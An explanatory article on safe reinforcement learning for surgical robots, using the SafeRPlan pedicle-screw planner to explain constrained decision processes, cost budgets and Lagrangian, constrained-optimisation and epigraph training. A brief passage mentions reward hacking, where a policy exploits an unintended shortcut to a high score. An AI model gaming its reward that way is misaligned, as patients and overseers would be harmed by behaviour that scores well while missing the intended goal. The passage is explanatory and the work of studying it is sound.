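# Safe reinforcement learning for surgical robots: constrained decision processes and distance-based safety filters

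## What is a surgical robot deciding when it plans with reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, with a numerical score as its only feedback. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on the harm the program may cause while pursuing a higher score. In surgery, the decisions are movements of an instrument, such as how far to advance a drill or when to withdraw it. Most surgical robots in hospitals leave these decisions to a surgeon and follow either the surgeon's plan or the surgeon's hand movements.

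Drilling screw holes in the spine is a useful case for studying the alternative, because the target is small and surgeons already grade their errors in millimetres. Ao, Esfandiari and colleagues described a learned planner for this task in *Safe Deep RL for Intraoperative Planning of Pedicle Screw Placement* (2023). They published the journal version as *SafeRPlan* (2024), the name it now goes by.

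### The screw and the bone around it

Spinal fusion joins two or more vertebrae so that they no longer move against each other. The surgeon drives screws into the vertebrae from the back and connects the screws with metal rods. Each screw passes through a pedicle, one of the two short bridges of bone between the arch at the back of a vertebra and the load-bearing body at the front. A pedicle has a hard shell of cortical bone around a spongy core of cancellous bone, and a well-placed screw stays inside the core.

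A pedicle leaves little room for a screw. Digilli Ayaş, Soyal and colleagues (2026), in *Structural remodeling impact of osteophytes and Schmorl’s nodes on lumbar vertebral morphometry*, measured 90 dry lumbar vertebrae and found that pedicles averaged about 10 mm wide and 14 mm high, so the width limits the screw's diameter. A 7 mm screw in the exact centre of a 10 mm pedicle has 1.5 mm to spare on each side. The spinal canal is on the inner side and contains the spinal cord or, lower down, the bundle of nerve roots that continues it. Large blood vessels run in front of the vertebral body, and at chest level the lung is also close.

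A breach occurs when the drill or screw breaks through the cortical shell. Most breaches go outwards, away from the canal, where the wall is weakest. *Micro-computed tomography analysis of the lumbar pedicle wall* found that the outer wall at the pedicle's narrowest point consists largely of thin or sponge-like bone. A surgeon can remove such a screw and redirect it, but the same paper cites a measurement showing that redirected screws lose 24% of their pull-out strength.

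Surgeons grade the result on the Gertzbein-Robbins scale. *The accuracy of pedicle screw placement in thoracolumbar fractures* (Akre, Werner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scale as follows:

| Grade | Breach of the cortical shell |
|---|---|
| A | none |
| B | less than 2 mm |
| C | 2 mm to less than 4 mm |
| D | 4 mm to less than 6 mm |
| E | 6 mm or more, or a screw completely outside the pedicle |

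Grades A and B count as clinically acceptable. The scale measures distance but not direction, so a screw 3 mm into the spinal canal gets the same C as one 3 mm into the muscle beside the spine. Human surgeons score well on this scale, so a learned planner has a high standard to meet. Of the 313 screws that Akre and colleagues could grade, all from one Norwegian hospital, 96.8% were A or B, with hardly any difference between conventional X-ray guidance and three-dimensional navigation.

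### Following a plan made beforehand

In the usual robotic workflow, the patient has a computed tomography (CT) scan before the operation, and the surgeon marks each screw's entry point and direction on the scan. In the operating room, the system computes the shift and rotation that align the scan's coordinates with the patient, a step called registration. The robot then holds a drill guide on the planned line.

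This kind of registration is rigid, meaning it moves the scanned anatomy as a block. But the patient usually lies face up in the scanner and face down on the operating table, and the vertebrae shift relative to one another in between. Surgeons also change the alignment on purpose when they treat a fracture, and Akre and colleagues note that systems that match the bone surface to an earlier scan are vulnerable to changes in position or alignment during the operation.

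Errors in pedicle screw placement are as large as the clearances. Götschi, Maranta and colleagues, in *Automated multi-objective pedicle screw planning* (2026), put the typical difference between planned and actual screw position at 1 to 3 mm, and warn that 3 mm could in the worst case turn a grade A plan into a grade C screw. The surgeon who drew the manual plans in their comparison kept at least 1 mm between screw and cortical wall, so a sideways shift of 3 mm can put the screw 2 mm through the wall, where grade C begins. This can happen even when the plan is sound and the robot follows it correctly. Recalibrating during surgery seems to help. In patients with severe spinal curvature, *Real-Time navigation calibration for pedicle screw placement in neurofibromatosis Type 1–associated scoliosis* reports breach rates on the inner side of the curve of 27.5% with conventional navigation and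 10.8% with recalibration.

Some robots do more than hold a guide and physically prevent the tool from leaving the plan. The established technique is the virtual fixture, a boundary set in the robot's control software that the surgeon feels as resistance. It involves no learning. Koszulinski, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Global Workflow of a Comanipulation‐Based Robotic System for Cervical Spine Surgery*, built one for the neck, where surgeon and robot arm hold the drill together. The controller sets the tool's speed by dividing the force of the surgeon's push by a damping value. Damping is very high in every direction except along the drill's axis, so the tool slides along the planned line and hardly moves sideways. Along the axis, damping starts at 100 N·s/m and rises exponentially to 100,000 N·s/m over the last 5 mm before the target depth. If bone offered no resistance, a push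 of 10 N would move the tool at 100 mm per second before the damping starts to rise and at 0.1 mm per second at the target.

Surgeons tried the system on printed models of a cervical spine. Compared with freehand drilling, the robot halved sideways deviation from the planned line, cut angular deviation to an eighth, and reduced the average depth overshoot from 4 mm to 2 mm. Some of the remaining overshoot may have occurred because a wall made of damping slows a drill but never quite stops it. Despite this better accuracy, the drill perforated the bone in 9 of 38 robot-assisted holes (24%) and 5 of 25 freehand holes (20%). These samples are too small to show that the robot was worse, but there is no sign that it was safer. Three of the nine perforations were in the spine's narrowest pedicle, which measured 4.1 mm. A 3.5 mm screw, the size the surgeon later used in the cadaver from which the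 models came, would have 0.3 mm on each side there, while the robot's position error reached 3.3 mm in a separate motion-tracking test. A virtual fixture keeps the drill near the planned line, so it protects the patient only if that line has enough bone around it.

### Deciding again at every step

Two remedies need no learning. The surgical team can scan the patient on the table and plan from that scan, as Akre and colleagues' navigation group did, or use cameras to track markers on the bone and shift the plan as the bone moves. Both are in use and help. But a scan on the table takes time and exposes the patient to radiation, so nobody repeats it after every few millimetres of drilling, and tracking moves the existing plan without revising it.

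Ao and colleagues propose replanning after each movement, using whatever the robot can observe at that moment. They envision using an ultrasound scan, from which software reconstructs the rear surface of the vertebra. This reconstruction shows much less than a CT scan. It leaves out the front of the bone, the canal and the vessels, so the planner has to make up for the missing anatomy with what it learned in training.

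In reinforcement learning, the *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For the drill, this includes its position and angle, and the full shape of the bone and tissue around it. The robot receives only a *partial observation* of the state. In Ao and colleagues' planner, this is a block of 100 × 100 × 20 cells, each labelled as drill, visible bone surface or neither. The cells are 5 mm wide, which is more than the depth of a grade C breach, and the simulator also adds errors of a few millimetres to the surface to imitate imperfect ultrasound.

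An *action* is one of eleven choices. Ten move the drill in either direction along one of three axes or rotate it in either direction about one of two, and the eleventh keeps it still. The step size depends on the tissue. A forward step covers 5 mm outside the body, 4 mm in soft tissue, 1 mm in cortical bone and 2 mm in cancellous bone. Sideways steps shrink from 2 mm outside the body to 0.4 mm in soft tissue, and in bone the drill can neither move sideways nor rotate. The planner therefore chooses an entry point and an angle before the drill touches bone. After that, it can only advance, withdraw or wait, so it must back the drill out to correct a bad angle.

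The *transition* is the rule for how an action changes the state. It includes chance, so a 2 mm advance in cancellous bone comes out slightly longer or shorter because the simulator adds noise for the robot's inaccuracy and the patient's movement. The *reward* is the score for a single step, for example 2 points for 2 mm of new cancellous bone along the drill's path. A *policy* is the learned rule that maps the observation to the next action, usually by giving each action a probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the sum of rewards over a whole drilling attempt, averaged over the possible random outcomes.

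The planner represents its policy with an actor-critic network, a neural network with two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each of the eleven actions, and the critic estimates the remaining reward from the current position. Suppose the critic estimates 20 more points, the planner advances, and the attempt then collects 26. That is 6 more than estimated, so training makes advancing more likely in similar positions. If the attempt had collected 12, training would make advancing less likely.

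Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the training algorithm that Ao and colleagues use, limits how far one such correction can change the policy. It divides the new probability of an action by the old one, and changing the probability earns no further credit once this ratio leaves a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. For example, if an action had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 earns nothing more in that round. This keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the policy too much. The band restricts only changes to the policy and puts no limit on what the drill may do to the patient.

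### Why the training takes place in simulation

An untrained policy moves the drill more or less at random and improves by making mistakes, so it cannot be trained on patients. It also needs more practice than patients could provide. Ao and colleagues trained each policy for more than 5 million steps, which took about ten hours of computing. A physical drill that made one movement per second would need 58 days without a pause.

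Another advantage of simulation is that it can score each step against bone that the policy never sees, because the simulator contains the complete anatomy. Ao and colleagues took this anatomy from segmented magnetic resonance scans of five adults. Over many attempts, the network learns to associate visible surfaces with the hidden shapes that usually go with them. This works only to the extent that the next patient resembles the models, and five adults is a very small sample.

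Simulated tissue can also differ from real tissue. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning needs no explicit equations for how tissue responds. Somebody still has to build the simulator, though, and its errors carry over to the policy. The same paper describes a policy for cutting soft tissue that was trained in a detailed simulator but sometimes led to entanglement or unwanted tissue deformation on real material. Ao and colleagues' simulation lacks realistic soft-tissue deformation.

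### Why a penalty for harm does not rule it out

Subtracting points for harm is the natural way to make a policy careful, but the highest-scoring policy can still harm patients. Suppose a drill earns 1 point per millimetre of cancellous bone and loses 200 points if it breaks through the front of the vertebra. It can stop at 30 mm with no risk, or continue to 40 mm with a 2% chance of breaking through. Stopping earns 30 points and continuing earns an expected 40 − 0.02 × 200 = 36, so the highest-scoring policy continues and harms one patient in fifty on average.

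A penalty of 1,000 reverses this choice, since going on is now worth only 20. But if the next patient's anatomy lowers the risk to 0.5%, going on is worth 35 and the policy goes on again. With 10 points to gain, the policy will go on whenever the risk is below 10/P, however large the penalty P is. An enormous penalty may also make never drilling the best policy, because motion noise gives almost every useful movement some small chance of harm. Rare harms are also hard to learn from, because a breach that happens once in ten thousand attempts barely changes the averages used in training.

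The policy in the example above trades safety for depth even though the score is exactly what the designer meant, because adding both into a single score makes them exchangeable. This differs from reward hacking, in which a policy finds an unintended shortcut to a high score. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) calls reward hacking a persistent vulnerability of reinforcement learning. Ao and colleagues' reward penalized entering unsafe regions, but most of their policies still entered them in some test runs when no separate filter checked the moves.

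### How close learned planners are to patients

Researchers rank surgical robots on a scale of autonomy from Level 0, where the surgeon does everything, to Level 5, full autonomy. Shahid and colleagues cite a count of 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% were at Level 1, where the robot assists and the surgeon stays in control throughout. Three reached Level 3, or conditional autonomy, and none reached Level 4 or 5.

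A robot can rank as autonomous on this scale without using learning. The AquaBeam robot, at Level 2, removes prostate tissue by itself, following a treatment plan defined by the surgeon. A planner like SafeRPlan would also take over part of the planning, and no such system is close to routine use. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies of learning in surgical robotics, searching up to March 2026, and found no report of a robot acting autonomously under reinforcement learning in a living patient. Most of the evidence came from simulation. Only seven studies compared simulated with real performance, on tissue retraction, guidewire navigation and cutting. Their changes in success rate on real hardware ranged from a gain of 10 percentage points to a loss of 50. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation in line with regulation.

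## How is a surgical safety rule written as a constraint?

Under a constraint, reward and harm are totaled separately, and total harm must stay below a fixed limit regardless of the reward. If they were combined in a single score, enough reward could offset the harm.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the drill got there. A CMDP has seven parts:

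- S, the set of possible states
- A, the set of possible actions
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition rule, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- r(s, a), the reward for a step
- c(s, a), the cost of a step, here 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 if it is safe
- β, the budget, which is the most expected total cost that the designer allows
- ρ, the initial distribution, which gives the probability of each starting state (for a drill, the mix of patients, vertebrae and starting positions)

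For an operation of T steps, the objective is to find the policy that will

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ β.

E stands for the expected value. A designer may also use several costs, each with its own budget, as in the general definition in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026). A surgical planner could then have a budget of zero for touching the spinal cord and a larger one for millimetres of damaged muscle.

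Altman proved that when the states and actions are finite in number, some optimal policy needs no memory of earlier steps, but it may have to choose its actions at random. In the earlier example, the drill can stop for a safe 30 points or continue for 40 with a 2% chance of a breach. If a breach has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, continuing every time is over budget, with an expected cost of 0.02. The optimal policy continues in half of all operations, picked at random. Its expected cost is exactly 0.01, and it earns 35 points on average, compared with 30 for stopping every time. No surgeon would want to explain a decision as a random choice. The policy is random because the constraint limits harm only on average over many operations.

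Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve small CMDPs exactly. It treats the frequency of each action in each state as the unknown, which works because total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Drill planning is far too large for this method. The observation in SafeRPlan has 200,000 cells with three possible labels each, so the number of conceivable combinations has more than 95,000 digits, though most of them could never occur. Training therefore relies on simulated samples, often with a penalty on cost that rises while the policy exceeds its cost limit.

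### What a budget of 0.1 permits

Suppose the budget β is 0.1. Policy A breaches for one step in 10% of operations, so its expected cost is 0.10 × 1 = 0.1. Policy B breaches for ten steps in 1% of operations, so its expected cost is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Both just meet the budget, so the constraint doesn't favor either, even though in 1,000 operations policy A breaches in 100 patients and policy B in 10.

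Which policy is worse depends on facts that the cost leaves out. If a single step into the canal can injure the cord, policy A harms ten times as many people. If tissue recovers from a brief breach but not from a long one, policy B may be worse. The cost counts only unsafe steps unless the designer adds terms for depth, tissue type or lasting injury.

Many formulations also discount later costs, multiplying each cost by a factor slightly below 1 for each step that has passed. With a factor of 0.99, a breach at step 150 counts for only 0.22 of its original cost. This suits drilling poorly, because a drill that breaks through the front of the vertebra does so at the end. The journal version of SafeRPlan reports that most insertions finish within 150 steps. Discounting at this rate would therefore give a breach towards the large vessels one of the lowest costs, so a surgical budget makes more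 sense without discounting.

A budget of zero removes the ambiguity between A and B. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an operation. Whenever anything goes wrong, N is at least 1, so the average of N cannot be smaller than the share of operations in which something goes wrong:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ β.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) derives the first inequality by adding up the probabilities of a violation at each step. With β = 0.1, at most 10% of operations can contain a breach, and policy A reaches that maximum. With β = 0, the probability of a breach must be zero.

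The argument depends on costs never being negative. If each safe step had a cost of −0.01, 100 safe steps would cancel one unsafe step with a cost of 1. The expected total cost could then be zero even if every patient suffered a breach.

A budget of exactly zero is also very hard to meet. The simulator in SafeRPlan adds unbounded Gaussian noise to the drill's movements, so almost any useful movement carries a tiny probability of harm. A zero budget may therefore leave only policies that never drill. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy satisfies the constraints. For a surgical robot, it is better to treat zero as a target and test how far the policy falls short of it.

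### Limits on the chance of harm, the worst cases and single steps

Besides expected cost, a designer can limit the share of operations that contain any unsafe step. This is called a *probability constraint*, or chance constraint. A limit of 5% rules out policy A and permits policy B. A probability constraint is the easiest limit to explain to a patient, but it does not limit how bad the unsafe operations may be.

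A *tail-risk constraint* covers that gap. It usually limits conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of operations. Under policy A, all of the worst 5% have one unsafe step, so the CVaR is 1. Under policy B, one fifth of them have ten unsafe steps and the rest have none, so the CVaR is 2. This reverses the probability constraint's ranking. CVaR is attractive for surgery because it accounts for rare disasters, but estimating it takes many simulated operations because those disasters are rare. Collecting 100 operations from the worst 1% requires simulating 10,000. Shahid and colleagues list policy training under CVaR constraints among the central open problems in surgical robotics.

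A *state-wise constraint* applies at every step instead of to the operation as a whole. In its strict form, the cost of each step must stay within its limit with probability 1. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker form, in which only the expected cost of each step must stay within the limit. The weaker form can permit a lot of harm, because small risks add up. If each of 150 steps may carry a 0.1% chance of a breach, as many as 15% of operations could contain one.

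The table below compares the two policies under each limit, assuming that policy A always breaches at the last step and policy B during the last ten.

| Limit on | Promise to a patient | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Unsafe steps are few on average over all patients | 0.1 steps | 0.1 steps |
| Probability | Your chance of any unsafe step is small | 10% | 1% |
| Tail risk (worst 5%) | Even the unluckiest patients have few unsafe steps on average | 1 step | 2 steps |
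| Each step, in expectation | At no single moment is the chance of harm large | 10% | 1% |
| Each step, with certainty | No unsafe step will occur | fails | fails |

Handling a separate limit for every step is also slow. Zhao and colleagues say that computation grows with nearly the cube of the number of steps, so an operation twice as long takes almost eight times the computation. They instead limit the highest cost reached during the operation. The program tracks the highest cost so far, starting at zero. Whenever a step exceeds it, the program adds the increase to a total, and all other steps add nothing. If the cost is always 0 or 1, the first breach adds 1 and later breaches add 0, so the expected total is the probability that an operation contains any breach. For a yes-or-no safety rule, this state-wise method is therefore equivalent to a probability constraint, and it ranks policy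 B above policy A.

Some surgical costs cannot be kept at zero. Retracting tissue always strains it a little, so a rule against any strain would forbid the procedure. Ami Beuret, who applies constraint learning to ultrasound navigation, formulates surgical procedures as CMDPs and gives tissue strain as an example of a cost to keep below a budget. A suitable rule is that no patient's total strain may exceed a set amount. Wachi and colleagues show that such a rule can be converted into a limit on each step if the robot tracks how much of the budget remains. With a budget of 10 units and 3 already used, the next step may add at most 7. They also note that policies under strict constraints usually earn less reward.

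Safe Experience Reshaping, a surgical method described by Shahid and colleagues, already uses the strict form. It learns from past attempts where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies, then moves any unsafe action to the safe side before the robot carries it out. In tissue cutting and debridement (the removal of damaged tissue), it had substantially fewer violations than methods using fixed or adjustable penalties, with no loss in task success. It did not eliminate violations, because a learned boundary can be in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues also note that nobody can guarantee strict safety during training without knowing beforehand how actions change the state. If a drill trains in simulation, its mistakes there hurt no one, so the guarantee matters only after training.

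### How SafeRPlan defines an unsafe step

In the preprint, Ao and colleagues sort the anatomy around the vertebra into five groups: tissue the drill may cut (skin), tissue it should damage as little as possible (muscle), cortical bone, cancellous bone, and no-go zones (organs and nerves). They model each group as a three-dimensional volume and the drill as a cylinder. The cylinder has the diameter of the planned screw, usually 70% of the pedicle's width, so the safety test covers the space the screw will fill even if the drill bit is thinner.

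A state is unsafe if the cylinder overlaps a no-go zone at all or has broken through the bone. The preprint represents this inconsistently. It defines the cost as −1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one, but its penalty for entering an unsafe state uses 1 for unsafe. The printed recovery formula works only with −1, because with 1 it would reward pushing the drill deeper. Everything below uses one indicator, cₜ = 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and reverses the sign of the recovery formula to match its stated purpose. The sign also affects the budget, because every policy meets a limit of "zero or less" if costs are never positive. Ao and colleagues instead require a total of exactly zero, which works with either sign.

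The test is simple to compute but coarse. It assigns the same cost, 1 per step, to an overlap of one cubic millimetre and an overlap of the whole drill tip. A drill that passes a tenth of a millimetre from a nerve incurs no cost, because the rule includes no safety margin.

The journal version lists more unacceptable results. Besides damage to critical anatomy and a breakthrough of the vertebra, Ao and colleagues reject a screw that protrudes too far into the soft tissue at the side, using the Gertzbein-Robbins scale. They apply this last criterion only in validation, so a policy could satisfy the rule it was trained on in every attempt and still produce screws that fail the final check. Surgical judgement is hard to write down completely, which is one reason Beuret proposes learning constraints from experts' preferences instead of coding them all by hand.

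The simulated movements also determine which kinds of harm can occur. The preprint specifies rotations of up to 2.9° per step outside the body and about 0.6° in soft tissue. Each movement has a random error, which is the sum of a Gaussian and a uniform term. For a 2 mm advance in cancellous bone, this error is typically a little over 0.2 mm. If the planned stop is 0.5 mm short of an unsafe state, the drill will enter it roughly once in a hundred attempts.

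Without correction, the errors of 20 such advances would add up to about 1 mm, but the planner observes the drill's new position after each one. Once the drill is in bone, it can move only along its axis and the simulator adds no sideways error, so almost every violation comes from a forward step. This makes the safety filter's task much simpler. However, a real drill can skid or bend, and training under this rule would not prepare the policy for that.

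### The score that training maximises

The preprint sets the total cost to zero as its aim. But training does not solve the constrained problem directly. Ao and colleagues put the unsafe indicator into the reward and let proximal policy optimisation maximise one score with four weighted terms:

| Term | Weight | Value at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Bone | 1.0 | Change in the drill's depth in cancellous bone, in mm |
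| Muscle damage | 0.01 | Minus the newly damaged length of muscle, in mm |
| Entry | 0.4 | Minus all bone reward so far, at the step from safe to unsafe |
| Recovery | 2 | In an unsafe state, +1 for withdrawing and −1 for advancing |

The simulator computes the depth by dividing the volume of cancellous bone inside the drill by the drill's cross-section. A 7 mm drill has a cross-section of 38.5 mm², so 77 mm³ of new cancellous bone earns 2 points. If part of the drill runs through the cortical wall, the same advance earns less, which favours a path through the middle of the pedicle. Withdrawing the drill loses those points, so the bone terms add up to the final depth. The bone terms count only in the pedicle on the correct side.

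The simulator records all muscle that the drill has touched, so muscle damage never decreases. But at a weight of 0.01, the penalty for 100 mm of damaged muscle only equals the reward for 1 mm of bone. Ao and colleagues wanted the policy to prioritize depth and safety over sparing muscle.

The entry penalty takes away 40% of the bone reward the drill has collected. Suppose the drill is 40 mm deep and can advance another 2 mm, with probability p of ending up in an unsafe state. The advance earns 2 points. If the drill does end up in an unsafe state, it loses 0.4 × 42 = 16.8 points to the entry penalty and another 2 for advancing in that state. Ignoring later steps, advancing raises the expected score as long as p is below 2/18.8, or about 11%. A zero budget would not permit any such risk. The bone's anatomy somewhat reduces this conflict between reward and safety, since a cortical layer usually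 lies between the cancellous bone and the danger, and drilling through it earns nothing.

At shallow depths, the entry penalty is even weaker. After 10 mm of cancellous bone, the penalty for entering an unsafe state is 4 points. If the drill hits a nerve in the muscle, before it has collected any bone reward, the entry penalty is zero and only the 2 points for advancing remain. The penalty grows with the depth of the hole and does not depend on which structure the drill hits.

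Ao and colleagues chose the penalty weights to allow for exploration as well as safety. When they varied the weights for the journal version, too large a weight on muscle damage stopped the policy from exploring. Muscle covers the bone, so a policy that avoids muscle can hardly learn to drill.

SafeRPlan's recovery term reflects another choice, which is to continue the attempt after a breach so that the policy learns to withdraw. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a common way to encode a strict rule, in which any violation leads to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. Ending the attempt there would teach the policy nothing about what to do after a breach. Withdrawing is useful in surgery, though it can only limit an injury and cannot undo it.

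In the journal version, Ao and colleagues call the model a state-wise CMDP, which means safety has to hold at every step. With a yes-or-no cost and a limit of zero, this constraint permits exactly the same policies as one on expected total cost, because a sum of non-negative costs can average zero only if every cost is zero. The probability and tail-risk constraints also permit the same policies at zero. At higher limits, these constraints can differ. The new name describes the clinical requirement better, but the training reward still contains a weighted penalty for unsafe states. The reward's fourth term now encourages the policy to follow the path that human planners drew. In both versions, a separate safety filter checks the policy's moves after training.

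### A constraint on anatomy that the robot cannot see

The safety test requires the full shape of the bone, organs and nerves, but the policy receives only a noisy rear surface of the vertebra. In the preprint, each surface point has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 mm and a uniform error of up to ±2 mm. The combined error is typically about 1.5 mm, which is as large as the clearance on each side of a 7 mm screw in a 10 mm pedicle. Many points together locate the surface more accurately than one does, but even a perfect surface would not reveal the depth of the bone behind it.

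In a group of patients whose vertebrae look the same from behind, the drill might safely go 50 mm deep in 95% of them and only 45 mm in the other 5%. A planner with an image of the whole bone could stop at the right depth in each patient, but a policy that observes only the rear surface has to treat them all alike. If it drills to 48 mm, it breaches in 5% of patients, which a probability constraint of 5% allows. A breach is then certain for the patients with short vertebrae, no matter how often the robot repeats the attempt, and the risk is zero for the rest. A limit of zero protects everyone, but only by stopping at 45 mm in every patient. A strict constraint therefore sacrifices more drilling depth when anatomy is hidden, and better imaging would reduce that loss.

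The budget also applies to an average over the patients in ρ, the initial distribution. The training set comes from only five adults. If none of them has short vertebrae, the policy can meet a zero budget in simulation and still breach in the first patient who has them.

Partial observation also weakens the theory. Altman's result that an optimal policy needs no memory assumes that the policy observes the full state, whereas the "state" in the preprint is only the current observation. Earlier observations can contain useful information. A forward step is shorter in cortical bone than in cancellous bone, so the distance the drill has just covered is a clue to the tissue at its tip, but a policy without memory cannot use it. The simulator also sets the step size from the true tissue type. A real robot would have to detect the tissue, perhaps from the resistance to the drill, before it could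 apply the same steps.

The simulator calculates cₜ from the complete anatomy, which isn't available in the operating room. There, the robot has to estimate from its observations whether the constraint holds at a given moment. The filter in SafeRPlan does this by predicting how far the drill can advance before it reaches an unsafe state.

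## How is a policy trained to respect the constraint, and checked before use?

Ao and colleagues chose the penalty weights in SafeRPlan by hand and kept them fixed during training. A common alternative, the Lagrangian method, is to choose only the budget and let the training program adjust the penalty until the policy meets that budget.

### Letting training set the price of harm

The method combines reward and cost in one objective:

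L(π, μ) = E[r₁ + … + r_T] − μ × (E[c₁ + … + c_T] − β)

Here π is the policy and μ is the Lagrange multiplier, the number of reward points deducted for each unit of expected cost. Training alternates between improving π and adjusting μ.

In the policy step, μ stays constant. So does the product μβ, which no action can affect. Maximising L therefore amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − μc at each step, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) can do this without modification. The program then estimates the expected cost from a batch of simulated operations and updates the price:

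μ ← max(0, μ + η × (expected cost − β))

The learning rate η sets how much the penalty weight changes at each update. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the safety limit and falls while the policy is below it. It cannot drop below zero, because a negative weight would reward harm.

In the earlier example, the policy can stop safely at 30 mm or continue to 40 mm with a 2% chance of a breach, earning 1 point per millimetre. The budget is again 0.01, the learning rate is 1,000 and the price starts at zero. At first the policy always continues, which exceeds the budget by 0.01, so the price rises by 10 points per round. After 50 rounds it reaches 500, where the expected penalty for a 2% chance of a breach equals the 10 points gained by continuing. Just above 500, the policy always stops, so its chance of a breach is zero and the price falls by 10. From then on, the price moves around 500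 and the policy switches between always continuing and always stopping. Averaged over the rounds, it continues about half the time, which matches the optimal random policy for this budget.

With multiplier μ, stopping gives L = 30 + 0.01μ and continuing gives L = 40 − 0.02μ + 0.01μ = 40 − 0.01μ. The larger of the two falls until μ = 500 and then rises, so its minimum is 35, which is also the most any policy can earn within the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the two values agree under certain mathematical conditions, which they call strong duality.

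A budget is easier to set than a fixed penalty. A surgeon can discuss a limit of one breach in a hundred operations, but nobody knows how many millimetres of drilled bone should offset a breach. However, the multiplier is used only during training, so the finished policy does not check individual moves against the budget.

The policy in the example was over budget for the first 50 rounds and in about every second round after that. This is typical of the Lagrangian method, which, according to *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), often violates the constraint during training because the current penalty weight may still be too low. A developer who stops training in one of the over-budget rounds keeps a policy that violates the constraint.

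### Why a zero budget makes training unstable

With β = 0, the update for μ becomes μ ← max(0, μ + η × expected cost). Costs are never negative, so μ can never fall.

A budget of zero does no harm if a perfectly safe option exists. In the drill example, the penalty for a breach would pass 500 after 25 rounds, the policy would stop at 30 mm, and the penalty would then stay constant. But if motion noise gave even the 30 mm stop a 0.1% chance of a breach, the penalty would rise by about 1 point per round for as long as training lasted. With a budget of 0.002, it would fall by 1 point per round instead.

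A high penalty for each breach makes training more sensitive to chance. In a batch of 1,000 simulated operations with a 0.1% risk, no breaches and three breaches are both quite likely. With a penalty of 500, three breaches lower the batch's average score by 1.5 points. With a penalty of 5,000, they lower it by 15 points, half of the policy's average reward. The policy then changes drastically in response to bad luck, even though the higher penalty gives it no better information about how deep to drill. Eventually it may stop drilling altogether.

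*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives why the multiplier moves in only one direction, and *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports unstable training and poor performance when the permitted violation is zero. Both papers propose a rival method, which creates an incentive to emphasize this weakness, but the argument about the multiplier follows from the update rule alone. Developers can avoid the problem by setting the permitted violation slightly above zero, but this allows some harm.

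### Constrained policy optimisation

Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation in 2017. At each update, the program uses the latest simulated operations to estimate how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change that adds the most reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit, so it doesn't need a penalty weight that builds up over many rounds. It also keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates are reliable only for similar policies.

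Let q be the probability that the drill continues to 40 mm. The expected reward is 30 + 10q and the expected cost is 0.02q, so a budget of 0.01 allows q up to 0.5. If the policy starts at 0.2 and may change by at most 0.1 per update, it moves to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and stays there. If it starts at 0.9, it is over budget, so the updates lower q, regardless of reward, until the policy is back within the limit. The policy approaches the budget without switching back and forth as it did under the Lagrangian method. The state-wise method of Zhao and colleagues takes the same kind of step but limits the highest cost during an operation.

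The estimates still come from samples, so a step that is estimated to stay within the budget may exceed it. A budget of zero leaves no margin for such errors. A single breach in a batch puts the policy over the limit, and the next update then reduces cost even if the drilling gets worse. Each update also takes more computation than one in PPO, because the program has to work out how changes to the network's weights alter the whole policy.

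### The epigraph method

The epigraph method, named after the region on or above a function's graph, replaces the penalty weight with a target score. It also replaces the yes-or-no cost with a graded safety value h, which is negative when the tool is safe and positive when it is not. For a drill, h could be the distance to the boundary of the nearest no-go zone, counted as negative outside the zone and positive inside it, so that −2 means 2 mm of clearance and +1 means 1 mm of intrusion.

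For a target score T, training minimises the larger of two numbers:

- the worst value of h during the operation
- the shortfall, T minus the total reward

Suppose the drill has three possible plans.

| Plan | Reward | Worst h | Larger number if T = 40 | Larger number if T = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 30 mm | 30 | −2 | 10 | 5 |
| Stop at 35 mm | 35 | −0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Stop at 40 mm | 40 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

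With a target of 40, the best available result is 1, which is above zero, so no safe plan can reach the target. With a target of 35, the second plan achieves zero, so it is safe and meets the target. The highest target with a result of zero or less is 35, so the second plan is the best safe plan.

The published versions use z, an upper limit on performance cost that corresponds to −T here. Because z is added and never multiplied, a more demanding target doesn't enlarge the policy updates the way a large multiplier does. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* gives this as the reason for its more stable training. The target is also easier to interpret than a multiplier because it has the same units as the reward.

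The table shows that setting the target too high is dangerous, because the plan with the smallest result is then the one that breaches the constraint. The network therefore trains on many targets, and during use the robot has to choose one that it can reach safely. It chooses using a learned estimate of h, which may be wrong.

### Penalties and the epigraph method with a human operator

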